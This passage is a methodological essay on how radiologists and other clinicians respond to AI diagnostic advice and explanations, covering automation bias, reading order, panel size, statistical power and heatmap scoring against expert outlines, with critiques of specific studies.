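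In many diagnostic tasks, readers cannot move partway toward the advice. A reader who has written "rib fracture" and sees the advice "lung nodule" can only keep the answer or replace it. The same is true on the BI-RADS scale for mammograms when the advice is one category away from the reader's first answer. In such tasks, the average weight of advice is the share of readers who switched.

The formula also needs an initial judgement. If the advice is on the screen from the start, researchers don't know what the reader would have answered without it, so they can't calculate how far it changed the reader's answer. They could use the reader's unaided answer from another session, but readers don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the apparent change would be ordinary inconsistency.

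### What each reading order lets in

The order of events in a study therefore determines which effects can occur and which of them the researchers can see.

| Layout | What the reader does | Effects that can occur | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | Sees the AI's output, then looks at the image and answers | Pull towards advice seen first | Errors after right and wrong advice, but not how far the reader moved |
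| Both together | Sees image and AI output at once, then answers | The same pull, if the reader looks at the output first | The same, and it is unclear which the reader looked at first |
| AI second | Answers alone, sees the output, answers again | Revision towards wrong advice; sticking to one's own first answer | Switching and weight of advice |
| Crossover with washout | Reads once unaided and once aided, weeks apart | Those of whichever layout the aided session uses, plus practice if everyone has the same order | Each reader's accuracy with and without AI |

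In all four, the answer can influence how clinicians rate the explanations, unless the researchers hide the answer until the ratings are in.

Studies described as "AI first" often show the image and the AI's advice together. When both are on the same screen, readers choose their own order. In the mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, for instance, radiologists usually opened the heatmap before the AI's suggestion. To put the advice first, a study would show readers a risk score in the list of waiting patients before they opened the images.

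In the AI-second layout, a second look at the image can correct errors by itself, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the AI helped. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026), for example, three radiologists read 912 CT images without help and then with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, a drop from about 30 errors to about one.

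Heatmaps may not have caused this striking result, because all the readings with heatmaps came after the readings without them, and no group read the images twice unaided. The heatmaps also let the radiologists infer the model's answer, because a bright patch over a nodule suggests that the model has found cancer. The model was right 99% of the time in testing, so a radiologist who simply adopted its answers would have done almost as well as these three. Nady and colleagues also drew their 30,020 images from 790 patients, about 38 images each. The 912 images may therefore come from far fewer than 912 people, and recognising a tumour in one image makes it easier to recognise in neighbouring ones. In their abstract, they credit explainable AI with significantly better outcomes, but the study design cannot support that claim.

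A washout removes only some of these problems. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read screening mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system. Six weeks is long enough to forget most individual cases. But half of the women in the set had cancer, compared with roughly five or six per 1,000 in real screening, so the first session may have made the radiologists more likely to suspect cancer in the second. If half the radiologists had started with the AI, the researchers could have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the earlier session.

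### Mammograms with shifted recommendations

*Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* (2026) aimed to measure how strongly advice seen first sways readers and how far they revise towards wrong advice, and to test whether heatmaps reduce these effects. It is by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan, and colleagues. According to AuntMinnieEurope, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammography examinations unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. Two had little experience, two a moderate amount and two a great deal. Sessions were at least a month apart.

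In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, the AI's advice was a category like those of BI-RADS. For 30% of the examinations, they moved the advice by one category without telling the radiologists, which made it wrong but not obviously absurd. The advice appeared before the radiologist had decided in some cases and afterwards in others. With six readers and 60 altered examinations, each AI condition produced 360 readings with altered advice, 180 in each order.

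| Readings with altered advice | AI advice alone | AI advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first, and the reader followed it | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Advice shown second, and the reader gave up a correct first answer for it | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

Pesapane and colleagues call the first row automation bias and the second anchoring-related revision bias.

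The rows count different things. When the advice came first, there was no earlier answer to compare with, so the 65 readings probably include some in which the radiologist would have chosen the wrong category anyway. The 61 revisions include no such readings, because in each the radiologist had already given the right answer. But radiologists could abandon a correct answer only in readings where they had first given one. If the first answer was right in, say, 85% of the 180 readings, they abandoned it in about 40% of those readings, which is 34% of all 180.

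Inexperienced readers were more susceptible to wrong advice. Without heatmaps, the two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice seen first in 41.7% of cases and gave up a correct answer in 38.3%, compared with 30.0% and 28.3% for the two most experienced. With heatmaps, the least experienced pair followed wrong advice seen first in 20.0% of cases, and the most experienced pair were still misled in about one altered case in six. With two people in each group, these differences could easily reflect individual variation rather than experience.

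The apparent benefit of the heatmaps is large, but it shrinks a little under statistical adjustment. The odds ratio for following advice seen first is 0.38 from the raw counts and 0.56 after adjustment. For revising a correct answer, it is 0.41 from the raw counts and 0.61 after adjustment. An odds ratio of 0.56 would lower a rate of 36% to about 24%, rather than the 18% implied by the raw counts. That would still be a better result than in the two earlier experiments with heatmaps beside wrong advice, which found no significant benefit.

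Two features of the design could account for the difference without the heatmaps having explained anything.

The order of the conditions may have affected the results. AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions sequential and lists the heatmaps last, which suggests, but does not establish, that every radiologist saw the heatmaps in the final session. If so, they had already read the 200 examinations twice and received 60 wrong suggestions. Radiologists can forget a particular mammogram in a month and still remember that a system is unreliable. Those who had learned to discount the advice would have followed fewer wrong suggestions in the third session with or without a heatmap.

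There is some evidence that the radiologists had not stopped listening to the AI. On the examinations with unaltered advice, their accuracy was 90.1% with advice and heatmaps, compared with 86.2% unaided, and they should not have gained from advice they were ignoring. However, practice could also have produced a gain of about four points, and it would be more useful to compare their accuracy with that in the session with advice alone.

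The other feature is that the researchers created the errors by altering the recommendation after the model had produced it. A Grad-CAM heatmap explains the model's score for one category. If the model rated a lump as suspicious and the researchers changed the recommendation to "probably benign", a heatmap made for the model's real output would still be bright over the lump. The radiologist could see that the heatmap conflicted with the reassuring category and work out that something was wrong, without learning anything about how the model reasons.

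Real mistakes don't come with that clue, because the model that wrongly rates a lump as benign also produces the heatmap, and the two will usually fit together. AuntMinnieEurope's report doesn't specify which output the heatmaps belonged to. Grad-CAM works for any category that the model scores, so Pesapane and colleagues could have made the heatmaps for the altered category, in which case the clue would have been weaker.

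The study's data could probably settle this. Unless the model was perfect, it made some mistakes among the 140 examinations whose advice the researchers left unaltered. If radiologists also followed those mistakes half as often when they had heatmaps, the heatmaps were working as Pesapane and colleagues hoped. If the benefit is confined to the altered examinations, the mismatch is the more likely explanation.

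Radiologists follow wrong advice about a third of the time, whichever order they see it in, and this finding does not depend on either feature. As Pesapane and colleagues acknowledge, it can't be used to estimate how often this happens in hospitals, because the advice was wrong far more often than a deployed system's would be and half of the examinations showed cancer.

### Advice before or after a first opinion

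Pesapane and colleagues compared two orders with six readers. In *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026), Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one order or the other. Their December 2025 preprint reports results for 153 primary care physicians and 623 members of the public. Each person judged 12 photographs of skin. The public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles, while the physicians typed up to three possible diagnoses from a much wider range of diseases.

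Each participant saw the AI's prediction and confidence, either without an explanation or with one of three: a heatmap, similar images, or a written rationale from a language model. In the human-first order, participants answered without the AI output and then again with it in view. In the AI-first order, they answered with the output in view and then again after it had disappeared. Both groups therefore considered every photograph twice, a control that the lung CT study lacked.

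The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy. After both rounds, accuracy under the two orders differed by half a percentage point for the public and two points for the physicians. The confidence interval for the public excludes a difference of more than about three points, but the interval for the physicians extends to nine, so an important effect on their accuracy remains possible.

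The order seemed to change how many people deferred to the AI. Xu and colleagues call a participant deferential if the participant also erred on every case the AI got wrong. Among the public, the AI-first order raised the share of deferential people by 8.4 percentage points on average, which was not significant after adjustment. Among the physicians, the largest rise was 19 points, with written rationales. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and output, or about 19 per combination, so a 19-point rise is about four physicians.

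The definition of deference also suits these physicians poorly. Working alone, they named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases. If they had the same chance on each of the roughly two photographs the AI got wrong, about 78% of them would have missed both without following the AI (0.885 × 0.885). The measure suits members of the public better, since they were right about 70% of the time unaided.

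Zewe's article for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the most deferential users were also the worst performers without AI. This finding has the same weakness, because users avoid being classed as deferential by getting a hard case right. Better performers will therefore tend to avoid that label whatever they think of the AI.

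Xu and colleagues' results on order are at best suggestive evidence that clinicians should commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, though the paper calls them "clear evidence". They also report that seeing the AI's diagnosis first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. If that is right and overall accuracy was the same, seeing it first must have led to somewhat better outcomes when the AI was right, so the better order depends on how accurate the AI is.

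The experiment is also limited as evidence about explanations because the researchers changed when clinicians saw the whole output, including the prediction. The rise in deference therefore can't be attributed to seeing an explanation early. To isolate that effect, an experimenter would have to show everyone the prediction at the same time and vary only when they see the explanation.

On average, the physicians did best with the prediction alone, scoring eight points higher than with the prediction and a written rationale. The confidence interval for that difference runs from about 21 points in favour of the prediction alone to four in favour of the rationale. Zewe's report that clinicians "performed best" without an explanation is true of the averages, but the experiment was too imprecise to show whether the rationale did any harm.

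Zewe also reports that the clinicians were not misled by incorrect advice, and quotes Xu's explanation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it. For most of these photographs, that diagnosis was wrong. The clinicians were right 11.5% of the time without the AI, so bad advice could hardly have lowered their accuracy. Good advice could have raised it a great deal, since the AI was right in about 79% of cases. With its help, the physicians put the right disease first in about 33% of cases and somewhere among their three answers in about 60%. Many of them apparently added the AI's diagnosis to the list without believing it enough to put it first, which suggests they resisted good advice much more than they needed to.

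Written rationales did help the physicians in one way. Their confidence tracked their accuracy much better with a rationale than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 versus 0.08). A physician who knows which of their diagnoses are more likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist, and an accuracy score would not measure this benefit.

### Asking for a diagnosis first

To reduce anchoring, researchers most often propose having clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's output. Pesapane and colleagues suggest recording the reader's impression after an initial unaided read, and Xu and colleagues recommend the same order. This prevents the advice from shaping the first opinion, but clinicians can still revise that opinion afterwards. Pesapane's radiologists gave up correct answers in 61 readings, almost as often as they followed wrong advice seen first (65 readings).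 The two counts are not strictly comparable, but the gap should have been wider if committing first were a strong protection.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's output may also make clinicians stick with a wrong one. This may have happened to the neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours, though their study had no comparison group that saw the AI's output first. Where the software is usually right, wrongly rejecting its answers does more harm than wrongly accepting them, as the head CT trial found.

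Screening programmes can fit an unaided look into their routine. Conti and colleagues describe the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned mammograms to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, radiologists looked at each examination without the AI's marks and then with them, which requires less of them than writing down an answer before seeing the marks. This group found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading. The reading workload fell by almost half because the system sent only the highest-risk examinations to two readers. All the AI-supported readers used the same order, so the trial doesn't show that the order produced the benefit.

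A written first answer is useful even if it doesn't change the final diagnosis. A hospital that keeps the first and final answers can count how often its radiologists gave up a correct diagnosis, and calculate the weight of advice for cases in which the AI was wrong. Without the first answer, such an error looks like any other missed finding. Pesapane and colleagues also propose using the disagreements between radiologists and the AI for teaching. That seems more promising than general instruction about AI's weaknesses, since videos on that subject made no significant difference in Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues' experiment.

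### Showing more than one side

Another remedy is to stop giving clinicians a single answer. Federico Cabitza and colleagues call systems "judicial" when they set out the case for each possible diagnosis, as opposing lawyers would, and leave the verdict to the clinician. A judicial design gives the reader nothing to anchor on, provided that the arguments are equally long and well written and the screen gives no hint of which diagnosis the model ranks highest. Cabitza and colleagues also use the term "frictional" for designs that deliberately make agreeing with the machine take some effort.

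The closest evidence comes from one arm of Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, in which radiologists saw five possible diagnoses and mostly followed the first one even when it was wrong. This is not a fair test of the judicial idea, because a ranked list is itself advice. But it suggests that showing alternatives will not make readers deliberate if one of them is ranked first.

A properly balanced display loses more information as the model improves. If a system is right nine times out of ten, giving the wrong diagnosis equal space hides most of the information in its output. Extra steps to slow clinicians down on every case would also use up the time that hospitals hope to save.

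As a compromise, Xu and colleagues suggest showing clinicians a concise rationale in routine cases, and conflicting features or similar cases when the clinician's first diagnosis differs from the AI's. Clinicians would then make the extra effort when at least one of the two diagnoses must be wrong. This would not help when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. It also requires clinicians to make a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which is perhaps the best practical argument for that order.

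These proposals most often include similar cases, on the theory that comparing images keeps the reader's attention on the evidence. Ud Din and colleagues found several studies in which example-based explanations were associated with better results on tests of automation bias, but the evidence for heatmaps was less clear. The results from the public in Xu and colleagues' study are less encouraging. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw each kind of output.

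| AI output | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four outputs rank in the same order in every column. The outputs that helped people more when the advice was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. This was also true of similar images, although they differed from the bare prediction by only about two points in each direction. The participants had no medical training, and clinicians may compare images more carefully. However, the physicians who saw prototype cases beside chest X-rays were also usually wrong when the advice was wrong.

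In both experiments, the similar cases all had the diagnosis the AI suggested. A reader who compares a mole with several melanomas will find resemblances, because moles and melanomas look alike. Cabitza and colleagues propose showing the most similar cases for each possible diagnosis, so that the reader also sees harmless moles that look like this one. An experiment on that idea should compare it with showing only examples that share the AI's diagnosis, using the same AI advice for both and including enough wrong advice to test whether readers notice when the AI is wrong.

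## What small panels can and cannot show

Pesapane and colleagues studied anchoring with six radiologists, an ordinary number for research on AI explanations. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 imaging studies in which a median of 10 people evaluated the explanations, and 33 of the studies had 10 or fewer. Panels ranged from one person to 118 lay participants, and together they included 861 people.

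Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies (about 60%) as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low one. These figures add up to 52, so there is a small error somewhere. The ratings depend partly on panel size. After scoring each study's methods on a standard checklist, the reviewers rated any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as high risk whatever its score, and any study with 10 to 19 as moderate at best.

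They call these thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and based them on research into how many experts it takes to agree on the content of a questionnaire (at least 10) and how many interviews it takes before new themes stop appearing (about 12). These numbers are reasonable guides to whether a panel has voiced most of clinicians' opinions, but poor guides to whether it can detect an improvement in diagnosis. The panel of 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours was well above the highest threshold, but the study could easily have missed a gain of a point or two from the heatmap.

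Ten readers is not a small panel by the standards of radiology. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, a paper on statistical methods, gives 4 to 10 radiologists as the usual number for a diagnostic study. But explanations usually have small effects, which take more readers to detect.

Researchers can use a power analysis to work out beforehand how many readers they need. Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and the usual target is 80%. Ud Din and colleagues found that such analyses are rare in studies of explanations, and they single out the one in the study with lay participants.

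Low power makes positive results less reliable as well as negative ones. Suppose an explanation adds two points of accuracy and a study measures the gain with a standard error of three points. The measured gain will be statistically significant only if it is about six points or more, so any significant gain will be at least about three times the true one. If journals prefer significant results, the published gains from small studies will be exaggerated. Ud Din and colleagues mention two before-and-after studies, with nine and four readers, that reported better diagnoses with heatmaps or similar explanations. Those gains may be exaggerated in this way, though the explanations may also have been better than those in the larger studies that found no gain.

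### Why more cases cannot replace more readers

Researchers who can recruit only a few radiologists often ask each to read many cases, but readings by the same person tend to be alike. A radiologist who trusts software will follow much of its wrong advice, while a sceptical one will follow little. After 30 readings from the sceptic, another 30 add little to what researchers know about radiologists in general.

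A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose R readers each judge K cases, and a proportion p of all the readings have some feature, such as following wrong advice. If r is the correlation between two readings by the same reader, then approximately:

variance of p = p(1 − p) ÷ (R × K) × [1 + (K − 1) × r]

The part before the square brackets is the variance for R × K independent readings. The part in brackets is the factor by which the variance grows because each person gives several readings. If r is 0, the factor is 1, so the variance doesn't grow. If r is 1, each reader always gives the same answer, the factor is K, and the study has only as much information as R independent readings.

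In a mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six radiologists each read 30 cases in which wrong AI advice came first and had no heatmap. They followed the advice in 65 of the 180 readings, or 36%. If the readings were independent, the standard error would be 3.6 points and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 43%.

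If r is 0.1, a value assumed for illustration and not estimated from the study's data, the penalty is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. The 180 readings then count as only about 46 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 7.1 points. The interval also widens because researchers have only six readers from which to estimate how much readers vary. That leaves five degrees of freedom, so they multiply the standard error by 2.57 instead of the usual 1.96, and the interval runs from about 18% to 54%.

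On that assumption, radiologists in general might follow this kind of wrong advice less than a fifth of the time or more than half the time. The interval would be about 22% to 51% if r were 0.05, and 12% to 60% if r were 0.2.

The table shows what other panels would have achieved if the proportion had been 36% and r had been 0.1.

| Readers | Cases each | Total readings | Equivalent independent readings | 95% interval |
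|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30 | 180 | 46 | 18% to 54% |
| 6 | 300 | 1,800 | 58 | 20% to 52% |
| 12 | 30 | 360 | 92 | 25% to 47% |
| 30 | 6 | 180 | 120 | 27% to 45% |

Giving the six radiologists ten times as many cases hardly narrows the interval. Even with unlimited cases, the standard error would be about 6 points, because the variance can't fall below p(1 − p) × r ÷ R. Thirty radiologists reading six cases each would give a smaller standard error than six radiologists reading 300 each, with a tenth as many readings.

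Reader studies usually estimate the difference between conditions more precisely than the rate in either one. A sceptical radiologist is sceptical with and without a heatmap, so much of the variation between readers cancels out when researchers compare each reader's two results. Readers still differ in how they respond to the heatmap, and adding more cases cannot average out that variation.

The formula also does not account for readers often judging the same cases. If one mammogram is especially confusing, several of the six readers will probably get it wrong, which makes the readings even less independent.

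### Analyses that account for readers and cases

Multi-reader multi-case analysis is a set of statistical methods for studies in which several readers judge the same cases. The most widely used are versions of a method by Obuchowski and Rockette. The researcher first calculates a score for each reader under each condition, usually the area under the curve. The method treats each score as the sum of the condition's effect, the reader's general skill, that reader's particular response to the condition, and chance error. It allows the errors to be correlated, because the readers judged the same cases.

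When every clinician in a study reads under every condition, differences in general skill cancel out. The researcher then compares the average difference between conditions with how much that difference varies from reader to reader and how much it would probably vary with other cases. A modest average gain can be convincing if most readers improve by a similar amount, but not if half improve a lot and half get worse.

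Researchers often analyze yes-or-no results such as sensitivity with mixed models, which estimate the odds of a correct answer while accounting for differences in reader skill and case difficulty. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (2026) used the Obuchowski–Rockette method for the area under the curve and mixed models for sensitivity, specificity and accuracy.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give an example of how the number of readers affects the number of cases a study needs. Five radiologists had used two MRI techniques to look for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, in 114 patients. One technique had an area under the curve 0.044 higher than the other, just short of statistical significance. Hillis and Schartz calculated that a new study would need 213 cases with five readers, 170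 with six, or 134 with eight to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough.

These figures are for readers who use both techniques. If each reader used only one, the study would need 20 readers, 10 for each technique, and 135 cases. Researchers who assign a separate group to each kind of explanation, as Spitzer and colleagues did with written rationales, therefore need far more readers than a crossover design requires.

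The five-reader study would need only 126 cases if the researchers treated the readers as "fixed", which means drawing conclusions only about those five people. Treating the readers as "random" requires 87 more cases, because it means regarding them as a sample from a larger population and extending the conclusions to similar radiologists elsewhere. Hillis and Schartz recommend treating readers as random only when there are at least four, and preferably more. With fewer, they advise treating them as fixed. They also ask researchers to state which populations their conclusions apply to, and complain that papers too often leave this out.

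Four readers are the minimum for running the analysis, but they don't guarantee a precise answer, and using a mixed model doesn't guarantee a realistic estimate of uncertainty. AuntMinnieEurope reports that heatmaps reduced the odds of following wrong advice seen first to 0.56 times their previous level (confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71). The raw counts (65 of 180 and 32 of 180) would give an interval of about 0.23 to 0.62 even if every reading were independent, which is proportionally much wider than the published one. The published interval must be based on additional readings, or on a very close match between each reader's results in the two conditions. It would be worth checking how the full paper handled the six readers before relying on that interval.

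### What regulators ask for

US regulations require makers of medical image analysers, such as software that marks possible breast cancers and lung nodules, to show that their products improve readers' performance. The FDA's nonbinding guidance on these studies recommends a multi-reader multi-case design but sets no minimum number of readers. It recommends that manufacturers justify their number on statistical and clinical grounds, choose readers who represent the intended users, and report confidence intervals that account for variation between readers. According to an appendix, results from a few readers with similar training, such as colleagues from one clinic, may not apply to everyone who will use the software.

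This is good advice, and most research on explanations does not follow it. But the FDA generally considers the comparison between readers with and without the software most relevant, and that comparison cannot isolate the effect of an explanation.

Many products reach the market without a reader study. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, examined the public documents for 717 radiology devices and found testing with a human operator mentioned for only 56 (8%). The documents may leave out some tests, and not all of these devices needed a reader study, but most are meant to be used by a person.

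When manufacturers run reader studies, their panels tend to be larger than those in academic studies of explanations. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists studies that supported approvals in Japan, including five with 10, 18, 20, 20 and 44 readers. Those studies tested the software as a whole.

### Ten clinicians, ten responses

The average effect of an explanation can hide large differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They judged 65 images on their own, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with prototypes from earlier images of known age.

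The clinicians' estimates missed the true age by 23.5 days on average when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation too. Only the first improvement was significant. The model on its own missed by 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by adopting its answer.

The explanation produced an average gain of 1.4 days, but individual results ranged from an improvement of 7.1 days to a deterioration of 4.6 days. Six clinicians improved and four got worse. A study with only three of these clinicians could have found an average improvement of 6.7 days or an average deterioration of 3.4 days, depending on who was chosen. Two such studies could therefore have recommended opposite policies.

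The clinicians' reliance on the model varied just as much. On average, their estimates fell within the model's suggested range 70% of the time without explanations and 73% with them, but one clinician went from 49% to 98% and another from 97% to 69%. The second wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Two others agreed with the model on every image in both sessions, so there was almost no room for explanations to increase their reliance.

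Clinicians were also split on how useful the explanations were. They tended to give either high or low ratings, so an average of 3 out of 5 would have described almost none of them. Those who rated the explanations more helpful tended to improve their estimates more (the correlation between helpfulness ratings and change in error was −0.74). This is more encouraging than the evidence that clinicians misjudge what helps them. But with only ten clinicians, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.2 to −0.9, so the link could be weak or very strong.

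Nicolson and colleagues looked for characteristics that would predict who benefits, such as age, clinical experience and attitudes to AI, and found none that were known before the clinicians had used the explanations. This is weak evidence that no such characteristics exist, because in a group of ten a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach significance, and few traits predict behaviour that well. The result does agree with research they cite by Yu and colleagues, which found that years of experience did not predict which clinicians would gain from an AI system's predictions.

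Some of the variation is probably chance, since each clinician's average comes from only 65 images. Clinicians always saw the explanations last, after gaps that could be as short as a day, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Sonographers normally estimate fetal age by measuring the head, so nobody in the study had been trained to estimate it by eye.

Individual clinicians' changes in error had a standard deviation of about 4.3 days. The 95% interval for the explanation's average effect therefore runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, and detecting a true gain of 1.4 days with 80% power would take about 80 clinicians. Showing each clinician more images would reduce that number only to the extent that the variation comes from chance rather than real differences between clinicians. Given this estimate, the panel of 76 dermatologists who judged skin lesions with and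 without explanations seems less excessive.

### Agreement between raters

When clinicians rate explanations instead of diagnosing, researchers can check whether the panel agrees. Percentage agreement is misleading because people who guess will often agree too. Suppose two radiologists each accept 80% of the heatmaps they see. If they chose at random, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

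kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the two radiologists agreed on 74% of the heatmaps, kappa would be (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, so their agreement would be only slightly better than chance, even though 74% seems high.

For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the explanations rather than from differences between raters. The r in the calculation for the mammography study is a similar quantity, but it is the share that comes from differences between readers. A high r was undesirable in that calculation, whereas a high intraclass correlation in a rating study means that the raters see the same differences between displays.

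A panel's average rating can be reliable even if its members disagree a good deal. If the intraclass correlation for a single rater is 0.3, it is about 0.56 for the average of three raters and 0.81 for the average of ten. Ten clinicians may therefore be enough to rank several heatmap methods consistently. A reliable average predicts how another panel of ten would rate the displays, but it is a poor guide to how any one clinician will react, as the sonographers' ratings illustrate.

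Raters may agree poorly because they have different ideas of what a good explanation would contain. Nicolson and colleagues asked participants which features of each image they had used to estimate age. The answers varied widely, and each person used about eight different features over the session. Readers also disagree about diagnoses. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* notes that even trained radiologists vary in how they read mammograms, and that differences in the category they choose can lead to a biopsy for one patient and reassurance for another with the same findings. If two radiologists disagree about whether a lump is suspicious, they will probably disagree about a heatmap that makes it look suspicious.

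A reader may also disagree with their own earlier answer. Researchers can measure this by repeating some cases after a gap, which is useful because two readers are unlikely to agree with each other much more closely than each agrees with themselves.

### Who is on the panel

Readers are hard to recruit, so researchers often use the ones nearby. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, Jungmann, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2023) tested explanations with four radiologists from their own institute. One had 20 years' experience and read more than 3,000 mammograms a year, one specialised in abdominal imaging and read about 500, one read more than 1,000, and one was a resident two and a half years into training. The readers' initials, listed in the paper, match those of four of its authors.

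In the study by Jungmann and colleagues, none of the four radiologists had evaluated the mammograms in the previous 27 months, and they classified the images twice, six weeks apart, so that the researchers could see how consistent they were. But readers who helped to write the paper presumably knew what it was testing and may have wanted the explanations to work, and no statistical method can correct for that. The panel also had only one radiologist of each kind, so it cannot represent any one kind of reader.

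Many panels include a lot of trainees, who are easier to recruit than specialists. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study in Singapore, had 17 readers, including nine residents and only four consultants. It explains that residents vary more than experienced radiologists, so more of them are needed to measure that variation, and it cites advice to use at least four readers. This mix is sensible for learning about both groups, but only four of the readers are relevant to a hospital where consultants read all the mammograms.

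Testing an explanation on trainees can make it look better or worse than it would with specialists. Trainees have more to learn from a mark that shows where to look, as the emergency physicians seemed to with arrows on chest X-rays. They may also be more easily persuaded by an explanation of wrong advice, and because they are still learning the task, they may improve more with practice. In some tasks the difference between specialists and others may be slight. In one of the Japanese approval studies, three radiologists and seven non-specialists started with almost the same score and gained almost the same amount from the software, though three radiologists are too few to support a firm conclusion.

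Researchers who recruit a mixed panel may want to compare its subgroups, but these can be very small. *A domain knowledge-based interpretable deep learning system for improving clinical breast ultrasound* had nine radiologists, including a senior group of three with an average of 14 years' experience and a junior group of three with at most two years'. If one junior is unusually good or trusting, that person supplies a third of the evidence about juniors.

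Each experience group in the mammography study by Pesapane and colleagues had only two readers, which leaves one degree of freedom and raises the multiplier for a 95% interval from 1.96 to 12.7. With r at 0.1 again, the interval for how often inexperienced radiologists in general follow wrong advice would run from 0% to 100%. The study therefore provides almost no information about how experience affects reliance, and AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane and colleagues urge caution about the subgroups. Their proposal to include this kind of training in early-career education may still be sound, but it needs support from larger studies.

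### What a small panel is good for

Small panels are good at finding common problems. If a fifth of clinicians would misread a display, there is an 89% chance that at least one member of a panel of ten will misread it (1 − 0.8¹⁰), and a 67% chance with a panel of five. If radiologists commonly take red on a new heatmap to mean "diseased" rather than "important", a developer who watches five of them use it will probably discover the mistake, and recruiting 80 would waste their time.

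The same calculation shows why a small panel cannot establish that a display is safe. If one clinician in 50 would make a dangerous mistake with it, a panel of ten has only an 18% chance of including such a person. Even if all ten use the display without trouble, up to about a quarter of clinicians could still have trouble with it.

Small panels can also show that something is possible. Six radiologists were enough to show that experienced readers sometimes give up a correct answer when an AI system contradicts it, because they did so in 61 readings. Estimating how often radiologists in general do this would take a larger panel. Small panels can detect large effects too. Ten clinicians were enough for Nicolson and colleagues to detect that the model's estimates cut the average error by a third, but far too few to measure what the explanations added.

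Perhaps the most neglected use of a small study is to plan a larger one. The five radiologists who compared MRI techniques did not reach a firm answer, but Hillis and Schartz used their results to calculate how many readers and cases a firm answer would require. Such calculations are possible only if researchers publish each reader's results under each condition, as Nicolson and colleagues did for the effect of explanations. An average with a p-value is of little use for planning because it doesn't show whether a small gain came from every reader improving slightly or from a few improving a lot.

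## Comparing explanations with regions marked by experts

A panel of radiologists that is too small for measuring how heatmaps affect diagnoses can still outline the abnormalities in a set of images. Researchers can then score any number of heatmaps against those outlines without taking more of the radiologists' time. This gives a numerical score instead of an opinion, but the score still measures plausibility (whether the heatmap matches what experts would mark) rather than faithfulness (whether it shows what the model relied on).

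The expert either traces the edge of the abnormality, producing a mask, or draws a box around it. A heatmap has no edge, since it gives every pixel a value, so the researcher picks a threshold and keeps only the pixels above it. The researcher then scores how well the two regions match, usually with one of these measures:

- Intersection over union (IoU): the area that lies in both regions, divided by the area that lies in at least one of them.
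- Dice: twice the area that lies in both regions, divided by the sum of their areas.
- Pointing game: a hit if the hottest pixel of the heatmap lies inside the expert's region, and a miss otherwise. The share of hits across all images is the hit rate. This measure needs no threshold.

Suppose a lesion fills a square of 40 × 40 pixels, and the highlighted region is an 80 × 80 square around it. The two regions share 1,600 pixels and together cover 6,400, so the IoU is 0.25. Dice is 3,200 ÷ 8,000, or 0.40. If the hottest pixel falls in the lesion, the same heatmap counts as a hit in the pointing game. Dice is never lower than IoU for the same image (it equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU)), so heatmaps look better in a paper that reports Dice.

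The threshold matters just as much. If the heatmap fades evenly outwards from the centre of the lesion, a higher threshold leaves a smaller square:

| Region above the threshold | IoU | Dice | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
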